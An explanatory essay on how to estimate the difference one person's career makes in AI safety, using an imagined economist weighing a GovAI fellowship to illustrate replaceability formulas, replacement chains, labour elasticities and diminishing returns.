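# How one person's career can make a difference in AI safety: neglected work, work done differently, and work few people can do well

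## What it means for one person's career to make a difference

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Some people choose their jobs to lower these risks. They need a way to judge how much one career can add, because companies, governments and charities will hire someone and continue the work with or without any particular applicant.

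In the summer of 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was looking for a research fellow in London or Washington to do independent research for policymakers in government and industry. The *Opportunities Board*, a jobs list for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, listed the pay as £84,000 to £103,500, or $134,500 to $170,000. What would change if an economist who was leaving a finance ministry were offered the job and accepted it?

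The fellowship is in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Some of this work is research and some is ordinary government business. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the American side: officials at the Commerce Department administer export controls on AI chips, White House offices coordinate policy between agencies, and congressional committee staff help write bills. State governments, contractors such as RAND, and think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also hire people for similar work.

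Technical safety researchers test what AI models can do, look for ways to make them behave as intended, and work out how to supervise them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes the main roles: contributors to experiments, who are often software engineers; research leads, who often have a doctorate in machine learning; and theorists with a strong background in mathematics or computer science. They work at universities, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute, and frontier companies (those developing the most capable AI systems) such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One technical job advertised on the Effective Altruism board, based in London and paying up to £290,000, was for work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

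### From the job to the outcome

Before the economist can estimate anything, she needs a theory of change, an account of the steps that lead from her work to the outcome she wants. For example, she might write a paper on how quickly AI companies should have to report serious accidents. An official drafting a rule could read it and shorten the deadline. A company would then report a fault it would otherwise have kept quiet for a month, and its competitors would fix the same fault before it did more damage.

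GovAI cannot make the rule itself. Most think tanks have no formal powers, as 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* points out, and they get results by influencing people who do. So the plan works only if the paper influences an official. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* warns that even after a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference to it, or whether the policy did more good than harm.

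A theory of change is therefore a hypothesis, and its details are probably wrong, because few people can foresee their careers that far ahead, especially at the start. It still helps someone decide what to find out next. If the economist doubts that officials read papers like hers, she can ask several of them what they read before they last drafted a rule. Without a hypothesis, she would have no way to tell which information was useful, and would probably end up doing whatever her peers were doing. She can also consider two or three hypotheses at once, such as one involving the fellowship and another involving a job at a regulator, and look for next steps that would test more than one of them.

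BlueDot Impact, a London company that runs AI safety courses, has turned this into an exercise called *Personal Theory of Impact*, which takes at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants talk to people already working on a problem, try some of the work, and write one or two pages on what they would spend six months doing and why.

### Direct and counterfactual impact

Now suppose that every step works. The good that follows from the paper is the economist's direct impact: the good or harm her work does, before anyone asks what would have happened without her. Her counterfactual impact is a difference between two worlds:

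counterfactual impact = value of the world if she takes the job − value of the world if she does not

An action's direct impact can be good while its counterfactual impact is bad. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics out of the way and performs CPR on the injured person. The bystander revives the victim but, being less well trained, causes permanent damage to the spine. The bystander's direct impact is to save a life, but the counterfactual impact is to cause a spinal injury, because the victim would have recovered fully with the paramedics in charge.

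The bystander's impact depends on whether the paramedics are there. On an empty road, the same bystander giving the same clumsy CPR would have saved a life. For the same reason, nobody can work out a career's counterfactual impact from a CV and a job description alone.

Another example on the same page is a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. People give away a roughly constant share of national income each year, so 80,000 Hours reasons that the £1,000 would most likely have gone to another charity, and that the fundraiser does good only if their own charity uses it better. This argument relies heavily on one statistic, which is also consistent with giving falling whenever fundraisers stop asking. In that case, much of the £1,000 would be new money.

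Sometimes an experiment can show what would have happened without a programme. Scared Straight, an American programme meant to keep children out of crime, led to more offending than there would have been without it. Offending fell among the children who went through the programme, which made it appear to work, but it fell faster in the control group. A career has no control group, so whether the economist takes the fellowship or turns it down, she will have to estimate how the alternative would have gone.

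Her theory of change has a problem. If the work obviously needs doing, other people can see that too, many of them with more experience, and somebody is probably already doing it. She is less likely to have rivals in less obvious work, but then she is guessing about what needs doing. Research is especially prone to overlap. *Leading The Parade*, an essay on influence, compares some successful people to the person at the front of a parade, who seems to be leading it but has no effect on the route. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not.

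The catch has become more serious as AI safety has grown. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. But plenty of work stays undone even though everyone can see that it needs doing. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes the work of recruiting, training and supporting people in the field as badly neglected. It reports that some of the most promising roles are hard to fill because many qualified people would rather do research or policy themselves. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* treats estimating one's own impact as partly a matter of estimating whether other people are available and willing to do the work.

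### Three ways to make a difference

The economist's choice matters only if something goes worse when she says no. The work might not get done, or someone else might do it with different priorities or do it badly.

Neglected work is useful work that would stay undone, or be done much later, without a particular person. If a charity that trains AI safety researchers has searched for a director for a year and found nobody suitable, the person who finally accepts the job gets the training going. Work can be neglected for many reasons, from low pay to a shortage of people with the right skill.

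Work done differently is work that someone else would do anyway, but with other aims, priorities or judgments. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a journalist who spends a tenth of their time on important subjects that most people in the job would ignore. This kind of difference requires a job with some discretion, where the holder's own choices decide part of what happens. The philosopher MacAskill (2014) gives a purer case in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, where a graduate called Sophie could take a job paying $150,000 a year and give two-thirds of it to the best charities she knows. Someone else would happily take the job, but hardly anyone else would give the money away.

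Work few people can do well is work where your replacement would share your aims but do the job much worse, or where there is no adequate replacement. The paramedics are an example, since the bystander shared their aim but lacked their training. The difference you make depends on how much worse your replacement would do. When MacAskill imagines Sophie as a charity doctor instead, she saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. But a small gap in skill can also produce a large gap in results. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post by a civil servant on a discussion site for effective altruists, describes a donor who gives $1 million after talking to a good fundraiser and might have given nothing to a slightly weaker one.

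Some invented numbers show how far apart these cases can lie. Put the direct impact of the economist's first year at 10, on any scale. If GovAI would have left the post empty, her counterfactual impact is 10. If the next-best candidate would have written an equally competent paper on a less important subject, worth 4, it is 6. If that candidate would have written the same paper slightly less well, worth 9, it is 1. The economist does exactly the same work each time. (The numbers leave out what she would have done with her year otherwise, and also the replacement chain, the series of job moves that her decision sets off elsewhere.)

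One job can fit more than one of these descriptions because it involves many tasks. In *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a civil servant looks back over a career in policy and finds several kinds of contribution: doing the work better than the next-best candidate would have, being available in emergencies such as Covid-19, coming up with new ideas, and taking an important job that might otherwise have stood vacant for a couple of months. The economist's fellowship could also combine several kinds. If GovAI would have needed three months to find someone else, her first three months would be neglected work. She might then write one paper that GovAI had already planned, and write it better than the next-best candidate would have, and another on a subject that candidate would never have picked.

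She should not count the same paper twice, though. If nobody else would have written it, she can't also take credit for writing it better than the next-best candidate. Another researcher might have chosen a worse subject and also handled it less well, but subtracting the value of that researcher's paper from the value of hers accounts for both differences.

The categories also overlap. The journalist's stories would not have existed otherwise, so they could be called neglected work, although the newspaper would certainly have filled the post. The simplest rule is to go by the post, so if someone else would have held it, the journalist's contribution is work done differently. New ideas are harder to classify. The civil servant gives the example of an official who gets a pandemic strategy to cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. The official's colleagues would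 all have agreed with the idea but might not have thought of it, and whether to attribute it to unusual priorities or unusual knowledge is partly a matter of taste.

### Where the division comes from

This three-way division combines points that writers on career choice, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement, have made separately. MacAskill's paper, first published online in 2013, already compared the doctor who slightly outperforms her replacement with the donor who holds an ordinary job in an unusual way, but he used the contrast to argue for well-paid careers and large donations. The usual lesson at around that time was bleak. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, a post that the charity now labels out of date, argued that most readers would make almost no difference by taking a popular "ethical" career, because someone nearly as good would otherwise have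 done the job. It made an exception for people with special talents, whom it compared to the paramedic at the car crash.

All three ideas appear in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer may fail to fill the job, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and a journalist may write stories that other journalists would not. The charity offered these points as corrections to its earlier message, which it apologised for and worried had put people off good jobs. In its later page on counterfactuals, the one with the paramedics, it turned them into advice to look for neglected issues, use your position differently from the norm, and find a role that suits you better than it would suit your replacement.

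*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* distinguishes its categories more clearly but has only two, jobs that no one else would do and jobs where you are the best candidate. It sets aside careers such as party politics, where the next-best candidate may have very different values. Work done differently matters most in those careers.

The EA Forum, which hosts the post, goes further in its own entry on replaceability and measures only how much a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. That is enough to calculate the difference in impact, but the difference can be the same whether the other candidate has poor priorities or poor skills. The economist would have to investigate these two cases differently. She could ask GovAI what subjects the other finalists proposed to work on to learn about their priorities, or how far apart the finalists scored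 on the written test to learn about their skills.

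## What happens if you turn the job down

The scores of 10, 6 and 1 for the economist's fellowship left out what she would do with her year if she turned it down, and what the candidate she beat would do if she accepted. Either can change the answer, so the calculation should include both.

### Comparing the two worlds

If she accepts, she achieves v in the job. If GovAI would otherwise have hired the next-best candidate, that candidate now works somewhere else and adds m there.

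If she declines, she takes her next option and adds value *a* there. With probability *p*, someone else fills the fellowship and achieves *n*. Otherwise the post stays empty.

Her acceptance displaces the candidate only if GovAI would have hired them, so m counts with probability p as well. If GovAI would not have hired them, the candidate does the same thing in both worlds and drops out of the comparison. So:

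value if she accepts = v + p·m

value if she declines = p·n + a

impact = v − p·n + p·m − a

Suppose she would achieve 10 in the fellowship, and there is an 80% chance that GovAI would find someone else if she declined. That person would achieve 6 in the fellowship, or 2 elsewhere if she took the place. Her own next option is worth 3. The impact of accepting is then 10 − (0.8 × 6) + (0.8 × 2) − 3 = 3.8. If her next option were worth 7, the result would be −0.2 and she should say no, even though she would do excellent work at GovAI.

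The term p·n is what would get done in the post without her. Dividing it by v gives her replaceability, here 48%.

Both m and a are net values, so they already subtract what someone else would have achieved in that other work. Suppose the economist's next option is to stay at the finance ministry, where she achieves 8. If the ministry would replace her with someone who achieves 5, staying is worth 3. Jobs often continue after the people who hold them leave. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers class 56% of their vacancies as replacements for workers who quit.

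The three ways to make a difference are special cases of the formula. For neglected work, p is close to 0, so both middle terms vanish and the impact is v − a. For the other two, p is close to 1, and the impact is v − n + m − a. Work done differently has a low n because the next-best candidate would make other choices, and work few people can do well has a low n because that candidate is less able.

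The formula treats those two cases alike, but m is likely to differ between them. In the earlier example, a candidate who would write on a less important subject achieved 4, and a slightly weaker candidate with the same aims achieved 9. The first may add almost nothing elsewhere, while the second might add 5 at a similar organisation. The economist's impact would then be 3 in both cases (10 − 4 + 0 − 3 and 10 − 9 + 5 − 3), rather than 6 and 1.

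Being easy to replace is therefore less discouraging than it sounds. If the next-best candidate is as good as you and could do equally useful work elsewhere, then n and m both equal v, and the formula reduces to v − a whatever p is. You either do work that nobody else would have done or free someone to do other work just as good. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discuss this in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a podcast interview with Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Koehler objected that good openings might run out. If a field has only a hundred worthwhile jobs and you take the last one, the person you beat has nowhere useful to go. Todd accepted this but pointed out that almost anyone can give some money away, which sets a minimum for m, though perhaps a low one.

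### How quickly employers replace people

A job that attracts many applications can still have a p below 1, because refilling a post takes time and money, even in ordinary businesses. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The firms that lost a worker made an average of 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. If replacing people were easy, they would have hired someone almost at once. The death left their workforce smaller by an average of 0.34 of a worker in the first year and 0.12 in the second, with no detectable gap after that.

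Jäger and colleagues used changes in pay and hiring to estimate that replacing a worker who died cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. The cost was higher in areas where few people did the same kind of work.

A firm whose bookkeeper dies has to start its search from scratch, but GovAI would already have a shortlist, so a refused offer should leave a shorter gap. The study still suggests a better way to think about p, as the share of your time in the job during which someone else would have been doing it. If the economist would stay for two years and GovAI would need six months to find another fellow, p is about 0.75.

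### Following the replacement chain

The single term m can cover a long series of job moves. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who joins Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, and the developer whom B would have hired goes to Charity C. To use invented scores, suppose the first developer, Ana, would achieve 10 in any of the three jobs. Tom, the runner-up, would achieve 9, Lena, whom B would have hired, would achieve 7, and Raj, whom C would have hired, would achieve 4.

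| Employer | If Ana takes the job at A | If she turns it down | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | Ana, 10 | Tom, 9 | 1 |
| Charity B | Tom, 9 | Lena, 7 | 2 |
| Charity C | Lena, 7 | Raj, 4 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 20 | 6 |

Ana is only slightly better than Tom, but the three charities together gain 6. In the formula, v is 10, n is 9, p is 1 and m is 5, the combined gain at B and C. Tom and Lena work for one of the charities in either world, so they cancel out, and what remains is Ana's score minus Raj's. (This assumes that Raj ends up in a job that does neither good nor harm. The value of Ana's own next option still has to come off the total.)

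The result depends heavily on how the chain ends. If Charity C would have found nobody, Lena fills an empty post and the total gain is 10, the same as if Ana had filled an empty post herself. If Tom goes back to his old job at a bank and nobody else moves, the gain is 1. If each move after the first has a 50% chance of happening, the expected gain is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3, or 2.75.

Ana may also care less about the later moves. Tom applied for the same job, so he probably shares many of her priorities. Lena and Raj may not. If Charity C works on a problem Ana thinks is half as important, the gain of 3 there is worth only 1.5 to her.

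Todd's student thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls the comparison between a person and whoever would replace them Simple Analysis. This comparison misses the Iteration Effect, in which the replacement leaves a gap that someone else fills in turn. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis counts every step in this chain. He also defended a bolder claim, the Dominance Thesis, that the consequences of holding one job or another usually settle which career is ethically preferable. Applying this thesis requires very accurate estimates, since one broken link in the chain reduces Ana's total from 6 to 1.

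At about the same time, *The replaceability effect*, an early post from his charity 80,000 Hours on whether to become a banker, mentioned chains but concluded that their effects would be pretty small in such a competitive industry. This doesn't follow. Fierce competition makes each person only slightly better than the next, but a hundred gaps of 0.1 still add up to 10. The post was right that your other job would set off a chain too, which is why a has to be a net value.

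In practice, nobody can name everyone in a long chain. In draft notes, Christiano (2013) suggested comparing yourself with the marginal person instead, meaning the best person who is not yet working on a project and would join if it paid a little more. On a big project, the weakest person already there is a reasonable stand-in. In Ana's chain, that person is Raj.

Christiano used the comparison to decide whether someone should work on a project or earn money to fund it. Suppose a researcher achieves 10 units of work a year and could earn £100,000 elsewhere and donate all of it. If the marginal researcher achieves 6 units and would join for £50,000, her donations pay for two of them and the project gets 12 units, so she should leave. If the marginal researcher would want £75,000, her donations pay for only one and a third of them and the project gets 8 units, so she should stay. Christiano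 tentatively thought that effective altruists were undervaluing direct work. One reason was that people who care about a project work harder and more creatively in ways that an employer can't monitor, so it is hard to get the same work by paying someone who doesn't care.

### How many jobs one extra worker adds

A chain ends when somebody leaves the field or when an employer creates a job that would not otherwise have existed. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses textbook supply and demand to estimate how often each happens.

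One more person wants to work in a field, so pay falls very slightly. Employers hire a little more because workers have become cheaper, and a few workers leave because they could now do better elsewhere. Economists measure the strength of these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of labour demand, e_D, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of labour supply, e_S, is the percentage of workers who leave. Pay keeps falling until there is room for the newcomer, so new jobs and departures must add up to one person, and they divide in proportion to the two elasticities:

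extra jobs = e_D ÷ (e_D + e_S)

If the elasticities are equal, one extra worker adds half a job on average. If e_D is 1 and e_S is 3, each newcomer adds 0.25 of a job, so when four people join, three others leave and the field grows by one job. With e_D at 3 and e_S at 1, each newcomer adds 0.75 of a job. 80,000 Hours expects a figure below one half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere. It expects more than half in charities, because people who badly want to do that kind of work will accept slightly lower pay.

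Many people in AI safety want to do that particular work too, which should push the figure up. But employers may respond less than the model assumes. If salaries fall by 1%, a nonprofit with a grant for five researchers still can't hire a sixth.

This fraction differs from 1 − p. Even if GovAI is certain to fill its fellowship, so that p is 1, the economist's arrival can still add half a job to the field, because somebody further along the chain gets a post that would not otherwise have existed. That half-job then belongs in m. If there were a 50% chance that some fourth charity would create a job for Raj, where he would again achieve 4, Ana's expected gain would rise from 6 to 8.

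Suppose that 1,000 extra workers would lead employers to create 500 jobs. Each worker then adds half a job on average, even if most have no noticeable effect on salaries or hiring, because some of them must have led employers to create those jobs.

A bigger problem is that hardly anyone knows the elasticities. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how readily nurses move to or from an individual hospital when pay changes. The earlier one put the elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, the later one at about 0.1. With e_D at 1, the formula gives anything from about 0.2 to 0.9 extra jobs, which covers most of the possible range of 0 to 1. These figures would not apply to nursing as a whole, because a single hospital is a much narrower market than a profession, but they show that published estimates are likely to be of little help.

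#### Fixed numbers and hiring thresholds

The model doesn't hold in some professions because the number of places is fixed. Britain trains roughly a set number of barristers and doctors each year, so an extra applicant changes who gets in but barely changes how many qualify. The same is true of a fellowship programme with thirty places and a thousand applicants. But the cap may apply at only one stage of a career. Hospitals have some choice over how many qualified doctors to employ, and 80,000 Hours thinks 0.6 extra doctors for each one who joins is a reasonable estimate.

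The opposite happens when an employer hires everyone who is good enough. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says grows as fast as it can find qualified people. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take anyone else's place, so each good applicant adds close to one job. Another example, from 80,000 Hours, is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find people who met its criteria.

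Christiano questioned this in a comment under Kuhn's post, asking how the firm chose its threshold. He argued that as more people enter finance, the work becomes less profitable at the margin and firms raise their thresholds, so a newcomer does eventually keep someone out, perhaps at a different firm. Kuhn and Christiano can both be right over different periods. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd described a start-up with 50 staff and room for 1,000. It may hire everyone above its threshold until it reaches its natural size, which could take longer than most people stay in a job.

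An employer can have many strong applicants and still use threshold hiring. When Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recruited researchers in 2018, more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs. By Todd's account, it gave about twelve of them trials of several months and kept five. He concluded that it would have hired more people if more had been able to start doing good research immediately. It may also have had too few managers to train new researchers, in which case one more strong applicant would have made less difference.

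Todd also said in 2020 that anyone good enough at technical AI safety research could usually get a job. Applications to MATS have grown fast, so this may no longer be true.

Kuhn's broader complaint is that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would happen if you turned a job down. Employers can't judge applicants well and applicants don't know what others earn, so you can learn very little about a particular job from general arguments about replaceability. Christiano agreed that many people were using the idea badly. But he thought that even if you know nothing about a field, it's better to start from the supply-and-demand estimate that taking a job adds somewhere between zero and one person to the work than to assume it adds exactly one.

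### Testing the shortcuts

Few people will follow a chain to its end, so it matters how inaccurate the simpler comparisons are. One writer on effective altruism tested them with a simulated labour market. It has two fields, each with its own people and jobs. Every person has a talent score, and every job has a multiplier because some jobs let the same person get more done. A worker's output is their talent score times their job's multiplier. Talent scores and multipliers both follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The most talented person in a field gets the best job, the next most talented gets the second-best, and so on until the jobs run out. Anyone left without a job produces nothing.

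The program then picks one employed person at random from each field and treats the pair as a single job-seeker, with one level of talent in field A and another in field B. It works out which field this person should choose by four methods:

- direct impact, which is just the person's own output
- the person's output minus that of the next-best candidate
- the person's output minus that of the last person hired in the field
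- full accounting, which adds up everyone's output in both fields for each possible choice

The writer ran this 10,000 times for each of four scenarios. The table shows how often each method chose field A.

| Field A compared with field B | Direct impact | Next-best candidate | Last person hired | Full accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with 1,000 people and 100 jobs each | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
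| Same size, but with more talented people | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Ten times as many people and jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Same number of jobs, five times as many people | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

In the third scenario, 100 people compete for 10 jobs in one field and 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs in another. The gap between one person and the next tends to be wider in the small field, so someone who looks only at the next-best candidate will think they matter more there, and picks the large field just 26% of the time. Someone who counts the whole chain of gains picks it about half the time, because the gains in the large field are smaller but the chain is longer.

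This mistake is easy to make in AI safety because the field is small and its specialisms are even smaller. A researcher who is clearly the best of five people working on a narrow question may conclude that they should stay, when moving to a busier area would have added just as much.

Direct impact is a misleading measure in the second and fourth scenarios. It overrates competitive fields because it leaves out the talented people who would take the job if you didn't.

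The table shows how often each method chose field A, not how often it chose correctly, so two methods could disagree in thousands of individual runs and still both finish near 50%. The comparison with the last person hired also does well partly because, in the simulation, employers always hire the best person available, nobody turns down a move, and every vacancy sets off a complete chain at once. If displaced candidates went back to their old jobs and the chain stopped there, the comparison with the next-best candidate would be the right one. The writer put only a 15% chance on people doing noticeably more good by comparing themselves with the last person hired.

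### How much the answer matters

The bleak early advice from 80,000 Hours rests on three assumptions: someone else will certainly take the job (p = 1), they will do it as well as you (n = v), and they would have done nothing useful otherwise (m = 0). Under these assumptions, the formula gives any job an impact of −a, which means that taking it only loses the value of whatever else you might have done.

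When Todd corrected the message for 80,000 Hours in 2015, he challenged all three. Besides the points about unfilled jobs and weaker runners-up, he noted that the person you displace can go and work somewhere else worthwhile. The fact that someone else might do the job shows only that your impact is lower than it looks, and not how much lower. If it is half, then half of a large benefit is still large. (So is half of a large harm, which is why Todd also rejected "someone else would do it" as an excuse for taking a harmful job.)

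Todd had already suggested, in a comment under Kuhn's post, that an extra worker in an ordinary labour market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. By 2020 he guessed the average was 0.5, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd advised spending little time on the question, because people are usually far more uncertain about how much good an organisation does, or how well they would fit in, than about a correction of a half.

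That is sensible if the correction is about the same for every job, because then it hardly affects which job is best. It is less convincing if the correction varies between jobs. Corrections of 0.2 and 0.8 differ by a factor of four, which can reverse the order of two jobs even when one does twice as much direct good as the other. The sum is worth doing for someone choosing between a capped training scheme and a growing organisation that can't find staff, but probably not for someone choosing between two similar research posts.

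The formula also covers only one spell in one job. It ignores the skills and contacts a person carries into the next, which early in a career may be worth more than the work itself. It also makes v look easier to estimate than it is. Britain has around 100,000 doctors, and the most urgent patients would be treated with or without one more, so an extra doctor adds far less than the average doctor appears to achieve. In a very young organisation, an extra person can add more than the average, because they let everyone specialise.

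Management time also complicates n. Christiano points out that a worker who does two-thirds as much work is worth much less than two-thirds as much to an employer, because training and supervising them takes just as long. If GovAI loses 3 points of work to supervising each fellow, a fellow who produces 9 points adds a net 6, and one who produces 6 adds only 3.

The simplest way to narrow these estimates, which Todd recommended in 2015, is to ask the employer what they would do if they could not hire you. If GovAI would offer the job to the runner-up right away, p is near 1 and the economist should find out more about the runner-up. If it would advertise again in the spring, p is 0 for several months. If it would drop the project, she should treat the work as neglected.

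An employer trying to win over a candidate has a reason to say that no one else is suitable. So it may be better to ask what happened the last time someone turned down an offer, and how long the post then stayed empty. The economist could also ask where previous finalists went to work, which would give her some evidence about m. Christiano suggested asking what the employer's marginal hire is like, and whether that person seems better or worse suited to the job than you are. An employer can answer that from experience, without guessing what you might do with the rest of your career.

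## Doing work that nobody else would do

Suppose that instead of the fellowship, the economist considers work that nobody has advertised. Regulators will soon receive accident reports from AI companies, and few of their staff know how to read them. She could set up a course to teach the staff. If nobody else would ever do this, p is 0 and her impact is v − a, the full value of the course minus the value of her next option.

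*The Road Less Travelled*, an early post by the charity 80,000 Hours, argued for looking for work that nobody else would do and gave neglected tropical diseases as an example. Drug companies were giving the treatments away, and distributing them cost 50p per person per year. The diseases got little attention because they rarely affect Westerners and tend not to kill.

This was a good opportunity for two reasons. So little money had been spent that plenty of cheap treatment was still left to fund, and nobody else was about to fund it. Either can be true without the other. A tiny field may have plenty of easy work that other people are about to start, while a crowded field may contain one useful job that nobody else will ever take on.

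### Diminishing returns

People who work on a problem usually begin with whatever does the most good for the least effort, so latecomers find harder or less valuable things to do. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a rough law for areas that contain many different problems: the benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources people put in. If N is the number of workers and k is a constant that reflects how much good the field can do, then:

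value of the field's work = k × ln(N)

value added by one more worker ≈ k ÷ N

The next worker adds ten times as much in a field of 100 people (k/100) as in a field of 1,000 (k/1,000).

Some of the evidence comes from medicine. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, as the law predicts. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there may be other reasons for this. Nicholas Rescher had already found the same pattern in the number of first-rate scientific discoveries.

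The tenfold advantage disappears if k is ten times greater in the larger field. This may be common. People who share your aims and know the facts tend to go where they can do the most good, so a field may be small because it has less to offer. Neglect is a better guide when people have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the value of the work, as they did with diseases that Westerners rarely catch.

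The law is also least reliable in very new fields, where someone looking for neglected work is likely to end up. In one count that Cotton-Barratt cites, the number of first-rate contributors in new fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If value follows the same curve, the next worker adds only about three times as much in a field of 100 people as in a field of 1,000.

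When nobody works in a field, k/N is infinite, which is absurd, since the first person often achieves very little. *A cause can be too neglected* describes how its writer was drawn to the welfare of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes because almost nobody worked on either, and later came to see this neglect as a disadvantage too. A newcomer has no earlier research to build on. A new organisation consists entirely of beginners, has no mentors, and must raise money for a problem donors have never heard of.

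The economist's course could run into this in several ways. She might spend a year writing it before anyone learns anything. It might also need a former inspector and an engineer, in which case the first two people to join would achieve nothing until the third arrived. If no law yet requires companies to report accidents, someone has to get one passed before the training is useful. In all these cases, an extra person adds more as the field grows, at least for a while.

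A comment under the same post suggests asking what the effort you are prepared to commit would achieve, rather than what one more person or dollar would. A year of preparation might easily be worthwhile if the economist then spent five years on the work, but it would not be for six months of work, unless she mainly wanted to find out whether the idea was any good so that someone else could carry on.

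### How much sooner the work gets done

Useful work that nobody is doing today often gets done eventually. The first person to do it usually makes it happen sooner, so estimating their impact means estimating how much sooner.

Suppose the economist's course would produce 100 units of value a year for ten years, after which regulators will train their own staff. If she did nothing, there is a 70% chance that someone else would start an equally good course in two years, and a 30% chance that nobody would.

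expected time gained = (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 10) = 4.4 years

impact = 4.4 × 100 = 440

If she took credit for all 1,000 units of her direct impact, she would overstate the difference she made by more than a factor of two. Someone else would have been running a course for an average of 5.6 of the ten years, so p in the earlier formula is 0.56. We still need to subtract the value of what she would have done instead and add the value of the other person's alternative work. If that alternative work were worth 30 units a year, it would add 168 units over those 5.6 years.

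Of the 4.4 years, 3 come from the possibility that nobody else would ever have done the work. If she lowers her estimate of that chance from 30% to 5%, the gain falls to 2.4 years. If the rival would start in three years instead of two, the gain rises by only 0.7 years. So the estimate depends mostly on the chance that nobody else would do the work, which is the number she is least able to check.

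The substitute could also be an AI model. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to back-of-the-envelope estimates of how important, tractable and neglected a problem is, warns about work that is likely to be automated as soon as that becomes possible. If an AI model could write and teach the course three years from now, the economist would gain at most three years, even if no other person would have done it, and her expected gain would be 2.3 years.

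Finishing a piece of work slightly sooner can still matter a great deal if other work has to wait for it. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online discussion, includes a simple model in which scientists make one important discovery a year, always in the same order, and each is worth $1 billion a year. If someone makes a discovery a year early, all the later ones also come a year early, and the world is $1 billion better off every year for as long as the pattern lasts.

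Under logarithmic returns, by contrast, an extra year of work puts the field ahead by about k/N, where k is a constant and N is all the work done so far, and this lead halves whenever N doubles. If N doubles every two years, only about 3% of the lead is left after ten. The economist should therefore care whether anybody else's work depends on hers, especially in a field growing as fast as AI safety.

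### Calculus and information theory

People are poor judges of whether they are indispensable, and fame is a poor guide. *Leading The Parade* looks for two signs that a famous discoverer was replaceable: someone else made the discovery at about the same time, as happened with calculus, or it came soon after some new instrument or data made it possible. The essay's main example of someone hard to replace is Claude Shannon, who in 1948 published information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about twenty years earlier. No important new tool or demand had appeared since then, and the essay reports no known rival, so without Shannon it would probably have been decades before anyone worked out the core ideas.

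But Shannon did have rivals for his best-known formula, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data. *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (Rioul and Magossi, 2014) quotes Shannon's acknowledgement that Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan had independently developed similar formulas. Tuller finished the basic work in spring 1946 and did not learn the details of Shannon's until 1948. I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* counts seven other scientists who published similar formulas in 1948. It adds that some of their results were inaccurate or drew on Shannon's earlier work, and that all but one, the French engineer Jacques Laplume, moved in the same circles.

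Specialists disagree about what this implies. Rioul and Magossi quote Lars Lundheim, who considers the formula an idea whose time had come, and Robert McEliece, who thought Shannon's results so original that experts at the time could not see their significance. Both could be right if McEliece meant the whole theory, since other engineers had the formula within months but might well have needed years to develop the rest.

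Whether someone else would do the work can depend on how narrowly you describe it. Somebody will probably train regulators eventually, but someone else is much less likely to teach them what an economist knows about why companies under-report.

#### How often a rival turns up

Famous cases like calculus and Shannon's formula can't show how common rivals are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects better evidence. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are scooped before they finish. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a database before publication, two economists found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins.

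Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it in the next twenty years. The Cold War offers some support. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem to a Soviet colleague. It had stumped him for twenty years, and nobody he had asked in America could help. He learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

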